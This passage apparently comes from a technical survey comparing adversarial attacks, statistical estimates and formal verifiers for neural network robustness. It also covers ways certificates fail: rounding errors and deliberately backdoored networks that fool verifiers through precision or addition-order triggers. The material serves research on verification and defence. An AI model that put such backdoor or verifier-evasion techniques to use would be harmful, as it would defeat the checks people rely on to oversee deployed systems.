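The distances appear to be per-pixel averages, because without averaging, changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 would give an L2 distance of 2.8. If so, JSMA's L1 distance of 0.02 is equivalent to turning about 16 pixels from black to white.

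Where all three searches changed at least 97 per cent of the labels, JSMA found the closest adversarial examples, followed by DLV and then FGSM. At the lower settings, DLV had no advantage over FGSM under L2. FGSM with ε = 0.2 changed more labels than DLV with 75 units, at a smaller L2 distance. The average distances include only successful searches, so they can rise because a search starts to succeed on harder images.

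FGSM changes no pixel by more than ε, so these results show that at least 70.9 per cent of the images have an adversarial example within an L∞ radius of 0.2. A sound verifier could therefore certify at most 29.1 per cent of the images at that radius.

With a limit of 75 units, DLV found no adversarial example for 47.7 per cent of the images. JSMA with θ = 0.4 failed on only 1 per cent, so nearly all the images on which DLV failed had adversarial examples. Those examples may have lain outside the region DLV searched, but DLV's failure to find one was poor evidence that an image was robust.

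DLV did better with multi-path search. On one image of a 7, Huang and colleagues ran it in the input layer with the same change per pixel as JSMA. Both methods changed the label to 3, JSMA at an L2 distance of 0.17 and DLV at 0.14. FGSM changed the label only when ε reached 0.4. One image is too few to show that multi-path search is generally better, and the search can take longer than JSMA.

### DeepGame against other searches

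Wu and colleagues ran a larger comparison on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, excluding images the network already mislabelled. They measured how many pixels each program changed and allowed ten minutes per search. DeepGame used a version of A* that overestimates the remaining distance, which helps it find adversarial examples sooner but means it no longer gives a lower bound on the safe radius.

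The other programs included an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which treats the search as an optimisation problem, and SafeCV, an earlier version of the game.

| Program | MNIST: pixels changed | MNIST: seconds | CIFAR-10: pixels changed | CIFAR-10: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGame | 6.11 | 4.06 | 2.86 | 5.12 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 7.07 | 17.06 | 3.52 | 15.61 |
| L0-TRE | 10.85 | 0.17 | 2.62 | 0.25 |
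| DLV | 13.02 | 180.79 | 3.52 | 157.72 |
| SafeCV | 27.96 | 12.37 | 9.19 | 26.31 |
| JSMA | 33.86 | 3.16 | 19.61 | 0.79 |

DeepGame changed the fewest pixels on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, L0-TRE changed slightly fewer than DeepGame and was 20 times as fast. JSMA came last on both datasets, although it had found the closest adversarial examples in Huang and colleagues' test. The two tests used different distances, settings and networks, so neither ranking applies generally.

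Anyone relying on JSMA alone would have greatly overestimated how many pixels it takes to change a label. On MNIST, its average is more than five times DeepGame's, which is itself only an upper limit.

### Counting exactly how much of a region fails

Comparing a sampling test with a verifier is harder, because one estimates a violation rate and the other gives a yes or no. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, use a verifier to calculate the rate itself. Their method, exact counting, asks a complete verifier two questions about each cell:

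1. Does the cell contain an input that violates the property? If not, the whole cell is safe.
2. Does it contain an input that satisfies the property? If not, the whole cell is unsafe.
3. If the answer to both is yes, cut the cell in half and repeat.

The violation rate is the total size of the unsafe cells divided by the size of the region. In one example with two inputs between 0 and 1, rounding each input to two decimal places gives 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. The method finds that 8,951 of them violate the property, a rate of 87.7 per cent.

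Rounding the inputs ensures that the splitting ends, at the latest when each cell contains a single point. A boundary between safe and unsafe inputs usually runs diagonally through the cells, so with continuous inputs some cells would contain both kinds however small they became, and the splitting would never end.

Marzari and colleagues prove that counting violations is #P-complete, so it is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Finding one adversarial example is already NP-complete, and an exact count must include them all.

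For networks with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units, the method took between 196 and 234 minutes when there were two inputs. With five or ten inputs, it hadn't finished after 24 hours. It also timed out on every ACAS Xu network in the reported results.

CountingProVe, developed for these cases, combines sampling with exact counting. It samples violations, cuts the region so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining region is small enough to count its violations exactly, then doubles the count once for each cut.

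A single run can greatly overestimate the violation rate if the violations lie on the side it keeps. CountingProVe therefore reduces each estimate slightly and takes the lowest of many runs as its lower limit. With Marzari and colleagues' settings, one run may overestimate the rate with a probability of up to 98.6 per cent, but the chance that all 350 runs do so is below 1 per cent. Counting the safe inputs in the same way gives an upper limit. Poor sampling makes the limits looser but no less reliable, because the guarantee depends only on the random choice of sides.

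### Replacing the verifier with samples

*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) presents the same group's second method, ε-ProVe, which replaces the verifier with random points drawn in each cell. It labels a cell safe if every sampled point satisfies the property and unsafe if every sampled point violates it. Otherwise it splits the cell, down to a minimum size ε.

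A cell that ε-ProVe labels safe may still contain violations. If a share R of a cell is safe, n random points all miss the violations with probability R^n. The experiments used n = 3,500, which gives 99.9 per cent confidence that violations make up at most 0.5 per cent of each safe cell, for up to 10,000 cells at once.

The table compares ε-ProVe with exact counts where they were available, and otherwise with a million random samples. The navigation networks, which steer a robot, have 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units.

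| Network | Cells labelled safe | Safe share, ε-ProVe | Safe share, comparison | Time, ε-ProVe | Time, comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, first network | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% (exact) | 0.4 s | 234 min |
| Two inputs, second network | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% (exact) | 0.3 s | 196 min |
| Navigation, first network | 545 | 64.72% | 67.59% (sampled) | 60.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Navigation, second network | 1 | 100% | 100% (sampled) | 0.4 s | 0.4 s |
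| ACAS Xu 2.1 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25% (sampled) | 26.9 s | 0.6 s |
| ACAS Xu 3.3 | 1 | 100% | 100% (sampled) | 0.4 s | 0.5 s |

ε-ProVe's totals are slightly low because it leaves out small cells that contain both kinds of input. Plain sampling was much faster on two of the larger networks and took about as long on the other two, but it gives only the size of the safe share, whereas ε-ProVe also shows where the safe inputs are.

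In the two cases where ε-ProVe labelled the whole region safe, Marzari and colleagues checked the result with VeriNet, which proved that there were no violations. Such agreement isn't guaranteed. If one input in 10,000 violated the property, a sample of 3,500 random points would contain no violations about 70 per cent of the time, and ε-ProVe would then label the region 100 per cent safe. This would overstate the safe share by only 0.01 percentage points, but a complete verifier would find that the property doesn't hold.

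Marzari and colleagues also prove that ε-ProVe finds most of the safe inputs, but their experiments don't meet that theorem's conditions. With R at 99.5 per cent, the smallest permitted cell must fill more than 0.5 per cent of the region. Fewer than 200 such cells fit, but four runs in the table returned more than that. The limit on violations within each cell doesn't depend on this condition.

### How accurate is RoMA?

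Levy and colleagues wrote their own version of the exact counter and used it to check RoMA, which estimates violation rates by fitting a curve to confidence scores. They used the networks from Marzari and colleagues' first study, so their results can also be compared with CountingProVe's limits. The table converts RoMA's robustness scores into violation rates. For ACAS Xu, a violation is a wrong recommendation when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

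| Network | Exact count | RoMA | CountingProVe's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | 20.88% | 20.76% | 19.7 to 22.6% |
| Two inputs | 55.44% | 54.44% | 54.13 to 57.5% |
| Two inputs | 68.20% | 67.94% | 66.21 to 69.1% |
| Five inputs | 10.60% | 9.64% | 8.42 to 13.2% |
| Five inputs | 50.33% | 50.48% | 48.59 to 52.22% |
| Five inputs | 95.35% | 95.41% | 91.73 to 96.23% |
| Ten inputs | Timed out | 77.22% | 74.25 to 77.23% |
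| ACAS Xu 2.1 | Timed out | 0.82% | 0.45 to 5.01% |
| ACAS Xu 2.3 | Timed out | 1.76% | 1.23 to 4.21% |
| ACAS Xu 2.4 | Timed out | 1.04% | 0.74 to 3.43% |
| ACAS Xu 2.5 | Timed out | 1.91% | 1.67 to 4.10% |
| ACAS Xu 2.7 | Timed out | 2.79% | 2.35 to 5.22% |

RoMA was within one percentage point of all six exact counts, and all its estimates were within CountingProVe's limits. For ACAS Xu 2.1, its estimate of 0.82 per cent was close to the 0.75 per cent from a million random samples.

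For the three networks with two inputs, Levy and colleagues' exact counts are 0.10 to 0.22 points higher than those in the original study. A different grid or minimum cell size would be enough to explain this, since it changes how each program treats the cells along the boundary.

Their version was also much faster than the original. It took between 4 and 13 minutes with two inputs, and at most about an hour with five. RoMA took about eight minutes on each of these networks, so the exact count was faster on two of the smallest.

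The comparison is an easier test than the one-point margin suggests. The six networks had only 64 hidden units each, and their true violation rates ranged from 10.6 to 95.35 per cent. At such rates, counting violations among 10,000 random points would usually come within one percentage point of the true rate, without any fitted curve. The comparison doesn't test RoMA's main advantage, which is that it can estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in a small sample.

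An error of one percentage point matters much more when violations are rare. On the network with a true violation rate of 10.6 per cent, RoMA's estimate was too low by 0.96 points, about a tenth of the true rate. If the true rate were 0.01 per cent, a one-point error would be a hundred times that rate. RoMA's estimate could then be zero and still be within its margin, even though the region would contain violations and so could not be certified.

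Levy and Perl cite this comparison as evidence that statistical methods can provide the assurance that mission-critical systems need. They give ACAS Xu as an example of a network small enough for exact counting, but the exact counter timed out on all five ACAS Xu networks that Levy and colleagues tried, so no exact figure confirms RoMA's estimates for those networks. One percentage point is also ten million times the one-in-a-billion failure limit that Levy and Perl take from aviation.

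### Checking every typing error

Levy and colleagues also compared sampling with a complete count on a much larger network. They used two versions of BERT, a language model with about 110 million parameters, trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. The region around each sentence consisted of every version with one character replaced, a set small enough to check in full.

They first sampled 500 sentences and 500 variants of each. The confidence scores failed RoMA's test for normality, so its guarantee didn't apply. The average robustness in the sample was 94.44 per cent for one version and 93.94 per cent for the other, and checking every replacement in all 1,821 sentences gave 94.61 and 93.84 per cent.

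The two methods agreed to within 0.2 points and ranked the models in the same order. As with the small networks, violations were common. An average of 94.61 per cent does not determine how many sentences keep their label under every replacement, which is the figure corresponding to certified accuracy. The average would be about the same if one sentence in 20 failed on every variant or if every sentence failed on one variant in 20.

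### Certified and attacked accuracy

For image classifiers, researchers usually compare certified accuracy with attacked accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which an attack finds no adversarial example. Maleki and colleagues use certified accuracy as a lower limit on the true robust accuracy and attacked accuracy as an upper limit.

The gap between the lower and upper limits contains images with an adversarial example that the attack missed but a complete verifier found, and images on which neither program reached a conclusion. Counting the verifier's counterexamples as well lowers the upper limit and leaves only the undecided images in the gap.

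The table's three examples are Maleki and colleagues' MNIST test of two incomplete verifiers, the wide CIFAR-10 network from Kaulen's experiment (L∞ radius 2/255, up to 1,000 seconds per image), and the CIFAR-100 set from the 2026 verification competition.

| Images | Certified | Undecided | Mislabelled or adversarial example found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36% | 12% | 52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.3% | 14.3% | 25.4% |
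| CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 20% | 16.5% |

These rows can't be used to rank the image collections, because the networks and radii differ and the competition's organisers left out the easiest images and limited the number with known adversarial examples. Kaulen's experiment is the most representative because it used a full test set, and even there about one image in seven remained undecided.

On MNIST, the size of the gap depended heavily on the verifier. The faster verifier certified 14 per cent of the images and the slower one 22 per cent. Together they certified 36 per cent, which suggests that no image was certified by both. With the same network and attack, the slower verifier alone would have left 26 per cent of the images undecided instead of 12 per cent.

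On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple's quick attack found every counterexample that α,β-CROWN found. Among the images that α,β-CROWN settled, the attack therefore failed only on those that were robust. The undecided images may still have adversarial examples, because examples that are hard for an attack to find may also be hard for a verifier to find.

### The dispute over CLEVER

The best-known attempt to estimate a lower limit on the safe radius without a verifier is CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018. It samples batches of random points in the region, measures the slope of the margin at each point, and records the steepest slope in each batch. It then fits an extreme value distribution to these maximum slopes to estimate the steepest slope anywhere in the region. The score is the margin at the original input divided by this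 estimate.

With the true maximum slope, CLEVER's calculation would give the Lipschitz certificate from the section on grids. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He showed that CLEVER's score can be too high when a network has masked gradients, meaning that its slopes give little information about where the label changes. Gradient masking also makes many attacks fail, so CLEVER can fail in the same cases as the tests it was meant to improve on.

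The three-unit network from the opening section shows how this can happen. Suppose an extra first layer rounds x to the nearest 0.1. The margin then changes only in jumps, and the slope is zero between them. The slope would be zero at every random point, which suggests that the label never changes, but it still changes at 0.55.

CLEVER's developers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) that CLEVER uses the network's raw scores, so it avoids the vanishing gradients that appear when a network converts its scores into confidences close to 0 or 1. It also measures gradients at many random points, and some of those points are likely to fall outside any small area where the gradients are masked. The developers accepted that layers without useful gradients, such as one that rounds the input, remained a concern and needed separate treatment.

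One fix is to ignore the rounding when calculating the slope. In the three-unit network, this gives slopes of up to 20 and a score of 0.05, below the true distance of 0.55. Such fixes can make CLEVER more accurate on networks with masked gradients, but they don't answer Goodfellow's more general point. CLEVER's score may help to compare networks, but it is not a certificate, because random points can still miss the steepest part of the region and the fitted distribution can't guarantee how steep it is. Webb and colleagues found that CLEVER often exceeded the distance to a known adversarial example, which supports Goodfellow's view.

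### Using tests and proofs together

Attacks and verifiers work well in sequence because each can settle cases that the other handles badly. An attack can quickly find adversarial examples for some images, which therefore cannot be proved robust, and one or more verifiers can then check the rest.

In Maleki and colleagues' MNIST results, attacks show that at most 48 per cent of the images are robust, and the fast verifier certifies 14 per cent, so the slow verifier would need to examine only the other 34 per cent. Maleki and colleagues also divide the slow verifier's work into stages. The verifier starts with a rough bound, adds constraints to tighten it, and stops as soon as it can certify the image. A faster version keeps only the constraints that improve the bound most. They report time savings of up to about 90 per cent.

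The order doesn't affect soundness, since a failed attack never counts as a proof. Reports should still list certified, broken and undecided results separately, because combining the certified and undecided results would give attacked accuracy instead of certified accuracy.

International standards also treat the two kinds of evidence separately. The ISO/IEC document cited in the opening section is Part 2 of the 24029 series and covers formal methods. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, gives an overview of statistical, formal and empirical methods. The standards bodies later began work on a third part about statistical methods.

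## When can a certificate be wrong or miss what matters?

A certificate may be false of the running system because that system computes something slightly different from the function in the proof. It may also be true but cover too little to be useful. Both problems can affect verifiers whose mathematics is correct. They are separate from the problem described in earlier sections, where verdicts fall short of proof because they rely on estimated Lipschitz constants or, in DLV's case, on steps that nobody has shown to be minimal.

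### Rounding

Most verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers. Computers instead use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round the result of each operation. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so just above 2^24 it can represent only even whole numbers, and 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24. *No Soundness in the Real World* points out that 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 is therefore 0 in single precision but 1 in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits.

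Suppose class A scores (2^24 + x) − 2^24, class B always scores 0.5, and the region runs from x = 0.8 to x = 1.2. In real arithmetic A scores x, so it wins throughout the region by at least 0.3, and a verifier can correctly certify this. In single precision, rounding makes A score 0 for x up to 1 and 2 for larger x, so the network's label changes from B to A inside the certified region.

Trained networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But a complete verifier certifies a region even if its smallest margin is also tiny, and rounding can then change the label.

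Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, looked for such cases with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns the robustness question into an optimisation problem for a commercial solver. They followed three steps:

1. Take a test image that MIPVerify certifies and dim it until MIPVerify can only just certify it.
2. Use MIPVerify to find the input in the region with the smallest margin.
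3. Change patches of that input at random, by up to 2 × 10^−7 of the brightness scale. Stay inside the region and keep each change that lowers the margin of the running network, until the label changes.

They tried this on 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing the network's convolutional layers, and found false certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. The Winograd method, which is faster than the others but makes larger rounding errors, produced 32 of the false certificates, 25 of them on the 32 CIFAR-10 images.

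The dimmed images were chosen to be as fragile as possible, but Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, also found adversarial examples within the certified radius of unaltered test images. In their attacks, rounding in the certifier's calculation had made the radius slightly too large.

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999 does not guarantee protection against rounding errors, because a network can magnify them by any amount. Loose bounds give some protection, but no guarantee either. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones, but it issued a false certificate for a network that Jia and Rinard designed themselves.

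An exact-arithmetic solver would remove the errors from the proof, but the network would have to run in exact arithmetic too, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offered this. Rounding every bound outward takes less computation, but the bounds must match the way the network runs. Random sampling would almost certainly miss adversarial examples like these, because they occur only where the margin is close to zero. An ordinary attack might also miss them, but Jia and Rinard's attack started from the weakest point the verifier could find.

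### Networks built to deceive a verifier

An attacker who supplies the network can hide much larger failures. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori and colleagues built networks with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that particular inputs trigger. A complete verifier still reported them robust because the networks exploited numerical errors in its optimisation solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász and colleagues tested one of these networks on a range of verifiers. Three that use optimisation wrongly reported it robust, but none of those that rely on bound propagation alone did.

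Bound propagation with outward rounding contains the correct real-number result, but Szász and colleagues' main point is that it may miss the result that the running network computes. One example is the sum of 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53 in double precision. Adding the ones first gives 512, but adding them one at a time after 2^53 and before −2^53 gives 0, because rounding removes each 1. A verifier that adds the ones first gets 512 as both its lower and upper bound, so it misses the 0 that a network using the other order would compute.

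The order of addition depends on the software library, the processor and the number of images in a batch. Szász and colleagues used sums like this one as switches in an MNIST network, which they designed to give wrong labels when a sum differed from its expected value. On a graphics processor, one version was 98.11 per cent accurate when it classified ten images at a time, but 0.11 per cent accurate when it classified them one by one.

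In a test of eight verifiers in ten configurations, all ten configurations missed a backdoor triggered by a change of precision. Three other backdoors were triggered by the order of addition. All ten configurations detected the easiest of these, four detected the middle one, and none detected the hardest.

The known remedy is to compute the bounds with the same precision and order of operations as the running network. This requires an environment where the order never changes, which rules out many fast parallel computations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

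Testing works better here than for Jia and Rinard's examples. An ordinary accuracy test would expose a network that gets nearly every image wrong, provided the tester uses the same hardware, software and batch size as the final system. The hardest backdoor would still have passed, because none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered it.

### A certificate that allows for rounding

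Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, adds an allowance for rounding to the Lipschitz certificate. In real arithmetic, that certificate requires the margin to exceed L·ε, where ε is the L2 radius and L is the margin's Lipschitz constant. A floating-point network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the constant of the real-number network and requires

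m − L·ε − E₁ − E₂ > 0

Here m is the margin that the running network computes at the original input, E₁ is an upper bound on the rounding error in m, and E₂ is an upper bound on the rounding error in the margin at any other input in the region. If m is 1, L is 2 and ε is 0.4, then 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 remains for rounding error. The certificate is still valid if E₁ and E₂ are both 0.05, because they add up to 0.1, but the certifier must not issue one if they are both 0.15, because they add up to 0.3.

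Murray limits the errors layer by layer. A layer can stretch the error it receives, and it adds a new error that grows with the size of the numbers it handles. The guarantee has several conditions:

- L must be valid throughout the region.
- No calculation in the region may overflow, meaning that it produces a number too large for the format. The certifier checks this.
- The activation functions must not round. ReLU meets this condition, but smooth functions such as the sigmoid do not.
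- The computer must follow the standard rounding rules. The error limits cover every order of addition, but not every hardware shortcut.

To see whether the allowance was necessary, Murray attacked the certificates of an earlier program by Tobler and colleagues, who had formally verified its code. That program works in exact arithmetic. On three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii Tobler and colleagues used, between 0.141 and 0.3, Murray found none with an attack restricted to storable images.

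Murray then added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the next layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, but the rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The earlier program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3, and the attack disproved 24 of those certificates. On a CIFAR-10 network altered in the same way, the attack disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent of the total. Murray's certifier rejected every case that the attacks had disproved.

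The allowance for rounding error also prevents some correct certificates from being issued. The table gives the share of test inputs certified in single precision. The last column uses a second run of the network in double precision to measure some of the rounding error instead of assuming its worst case.

| Data | Real arithmetic | With rounding allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
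| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes (characters) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |

CIFAR-10 images have far more input values than EMNIST images, so the numbers in the calculation, and their rounding errors, are larger relative to the certified radius. Network size does not explain the heavy loss on CIFAR-10, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 percentage points.

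A proof assistant checked the theory, but the certifier is a Python program that nobody has formally verified. The method certifies nothing in half precision, which keeps only 11 binary digits. Tests have covered only fully connected networks. Each network takes seconds to minutes to prepare, after which certifying an input takes a few milliseconds on a laptop.

### Quantised networks

Developers often quantise a network before they install it, which means replacing its weights, and often the values it computes, with a small set of evenly spaced numbers. This saves memory and time but changes the function much more than floating-point rounding does. Suppose the margin is

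0.34x₁ + 0.34x₂ − 0.66x₃

At the input (1, 1, 1), the margin is 0.02. Rounding the weights to one decimal place gives 0.3, 0.3 and −0.7, and the margin becomes −0.1. The quantised network therefore gives the original input a different label, so a certificate for the unquantised network is no evidence about the quantised one. Jin and colleagues note that verifiers designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantised ones.

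Developers can verify the quantised network itself, or prove a limit on how far its margin can differ from the original's. If the two margins differ by at most 0.1 throughout the region and the original margin is always above 0.1, neither network changes its label there. Murray notes that existing methods for bounding such differences assume both networks run in real arithmetic, so developers still have to account for rounding separately.

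Quantisation can also remove the rounding problem. Jia and Rinard suggest requiring all weights to be multiples of one number and all computed values to be multiples of another. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of the two numbers' product. If that product is 1/256, for example, and the computer's error is always below 1/512, rounding the result to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact answer. But the resulting network is coarser and needs its own training and verification methods, which in 2020 had been studied much less than those for ordinary networks.

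Testing the quantised version would reveal a large change like the one in the example. Random sampling could miss a small region where the labels changed, so the tester would also need to attack the quantised version directly.

### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs and can contain bugs. Jia and Rinard mention that users had seen Reluplex and MIPVerify return incorrect results on large benchmarks. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a benchmark aimed at floating-point errors on which 3 per cent of the tools' verdicts were wrong. The paper also reports that in the 2025 verification competition, the same verification could give different results on different hardware.

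A false proof is harder to spot than a false counterexample. Competition organisers can usually detect a false proof only if another program finds a counterexample. They can solve this by building test cases that hide a counterexample in the region, so that any claimed proof must be wrong. The counterexample has to be hard for attacks to find, because many verifiers run an attack first and would otherwise never reach the code that constructs proofs.

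*Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark for checking whether verifiers are sound. Test cases known to be robust instead show how often a verifier fails to prove something true, but they cannot expose a false proof. A verifier that passes either kind of test may still have bugs that the test cases do not trigger.

Formally verifying the certifier's code gives stronger assurance, but exact arithmetic made Tobler and colleagues' program slow. It took tens of hours to prepare for CIFAR-10, compared with 19.5 seconds for Murray's unverified program. Running two independent verifiers takes less effort and catches errors that only one of them makes, but it would not have caught the hardest backdoors in Szász and colleagues' study, which every verifier missed. Attacking certified regions can also expose a false proof.

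### Changes outside the region

A correct certificate covers only the region that the user chose. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image in which turning one pixel green changes the network's label from a red traffic light to a green one. That pixel's value can change by most of the brightness scale, which puts the altered image far outside an L∞ region of radius 2/255. They also show a real traffic sign on which somebody had altered the digit 3, and report that some modern cars misread signs. A certificate for slight changes to every pixel does not cover either case.

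Distance between pixel values is a poor measure of how similar two images look. If a white stroke on a black background moves one pixel to the side, some pixels change from black to white. The L∞ distance is then 1, the largest possible, although a person would hardly notice the difference.

Enlarging the region does not solve the problem, because a large enough region makes the robustness requirement itself wrong. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the region of L∞ radius 0.5 around any greyscale image contains the same plain grey image, since every pixel value is within 0.5 of the middle. A classifier cannot label that grey image both 3 and 8, so it cannot be robust at both a 3 and an 8 that it labels correctly.

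Developers can instead certify robustness to rotations, changes in lighting or camera movements with the methods described earlier, but each kind of change needs its own mathematical description and proof. No proof can establish that the developer has listed every change that matters. Random samples from the original region would not reveal a missing change either, but attacks that use other changes, such as altered signs photographed on a road, could.

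### Processing outside the proof

Many systems process their data before passing it to a neural network. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* describes a system from Thales and KTH Royal Institute of Technology that looks for faults in a satellite's reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn the satellite. The system receives each wheel's recorded speed over time, with estimates of its friction based on the motor's torque. A Python program works out how much of this is dry friction, which is caused by contact between solid surfaces. It then detects sudden changes in the dry friction and summarises them in histograms. Two small neural networks classify the histograms by type of fault and urgency.

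Marabou can verify the networks completely, but the engineers knew of no tool that could analyse the Python program. They therefore made ten noisy copies of a recording and ran the program on each. For each bar of the histogram, they took the lowest and highest of the ten values, and Marabou checked every histogram within those limits.

The resulting region can leave out histograms that noise could produce and include histograms that no recording could produce. Suppose a histogram has two bars that must add up to 1, and two noisy copies give (0.3, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.5). The limits are then 0.3 to 0.5 for the first bar and 0.5 to 0.7 for the second. They allow (0.3, 0.5), which is impossible because it adds up to 0.8, and they exclude (0.2, 0.8), which another noisy copy might give. A proof may therefore miss a real failure, and a counterexample may be an impossible histogram. In one case, Marabou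 found a histogram within the limits that changed a fault's urgency from level 1 to level 2, but this does not show that noise in the recording could do the same.

The engineers kept ten noisy copies because using 100 widened the limits by only about 2 per cent and took about nine times as long. If a bar's value varies continuously, its value in an eleventh random copy has a 2 in 11 chance of falling outside the range of the first ten. Most such copies may fall only slightly outside, but the proof does not cover them.

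A full proof would need guaranteed limits on the program's output for every allowed recording. The practical way to get them is to design the processing for verification, for instance as simple steps that a verifier can handle, which may mean rebuilding an existing system. Sampling has the advantage that it can test the whole system, from recording to label. But even if ten noisy copies all keep their label, the violation rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so a useful estimate needs many more copies.

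### One set of weights

A certificate holds for one trained network and does not carry over if a developer retrains that network. Training starts from random weights and usually processes the examples in a random order, and both depend on a number called the seed. Le and Cao trained ten small image classifiers on MNIST that differed only in their seeds, then ran α,β-CROWN on the same 100 test images for each network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

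The networks were almost equally accurate, averaging about 99.5 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. At an L∞ radius of 0.007, α,β-CROWN certified 54.3 per cent of the images on average, but the standard deviation between networks was 28.9 points. For ten networks for detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points.

Le and Cao compare these figures with 11 papers that report better certified robustness, none of which gives a confidence interval. The largest improvement in those papers is 9.85 points, so they argue that such gains may be due to chance. The comparison is a reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that the gains are illusory. Le and Cao used ordinary training, whereas many of those papers use networks trained specifically for certification. The MNIST figure also comes from a radius where the share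 certified falls steeply, from an average of 81.6 per cent at 0.006 to 22.3 per cent at 0.008, so a slight difference in typical safe radius between two networks produces a large difference in the share certified.

They also tested whether a network that did well on 50 of the images did well on the other 50. On MNIST it almost always did, with correlations of at least 0.966. On the Mars images the correlation fell as low as 0.311. With only 50 images in each half, chance can easily move a result by about seven points, which is more than the standard deviation between the Mars networks for most radii. The small samples may therefore explain part of the weak correlation.

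Le and Cao object to choosing the seed with the best certified result. The chosen network's certificates remain true, but it may score lower on new images. To estimate how well it will do, a developer should therefore verify it on images that were not used to choose the seed.

A claim about a training method has to be tested on several networks. Verifying ten networks on 100 images each could take up to 83 hours at a single radius. Attacking all ten would take much less time and would reveal large differences in how easily they fail. The developer has to verify the exact weights of the network that goes into use, and repeat the proof after any retraining.
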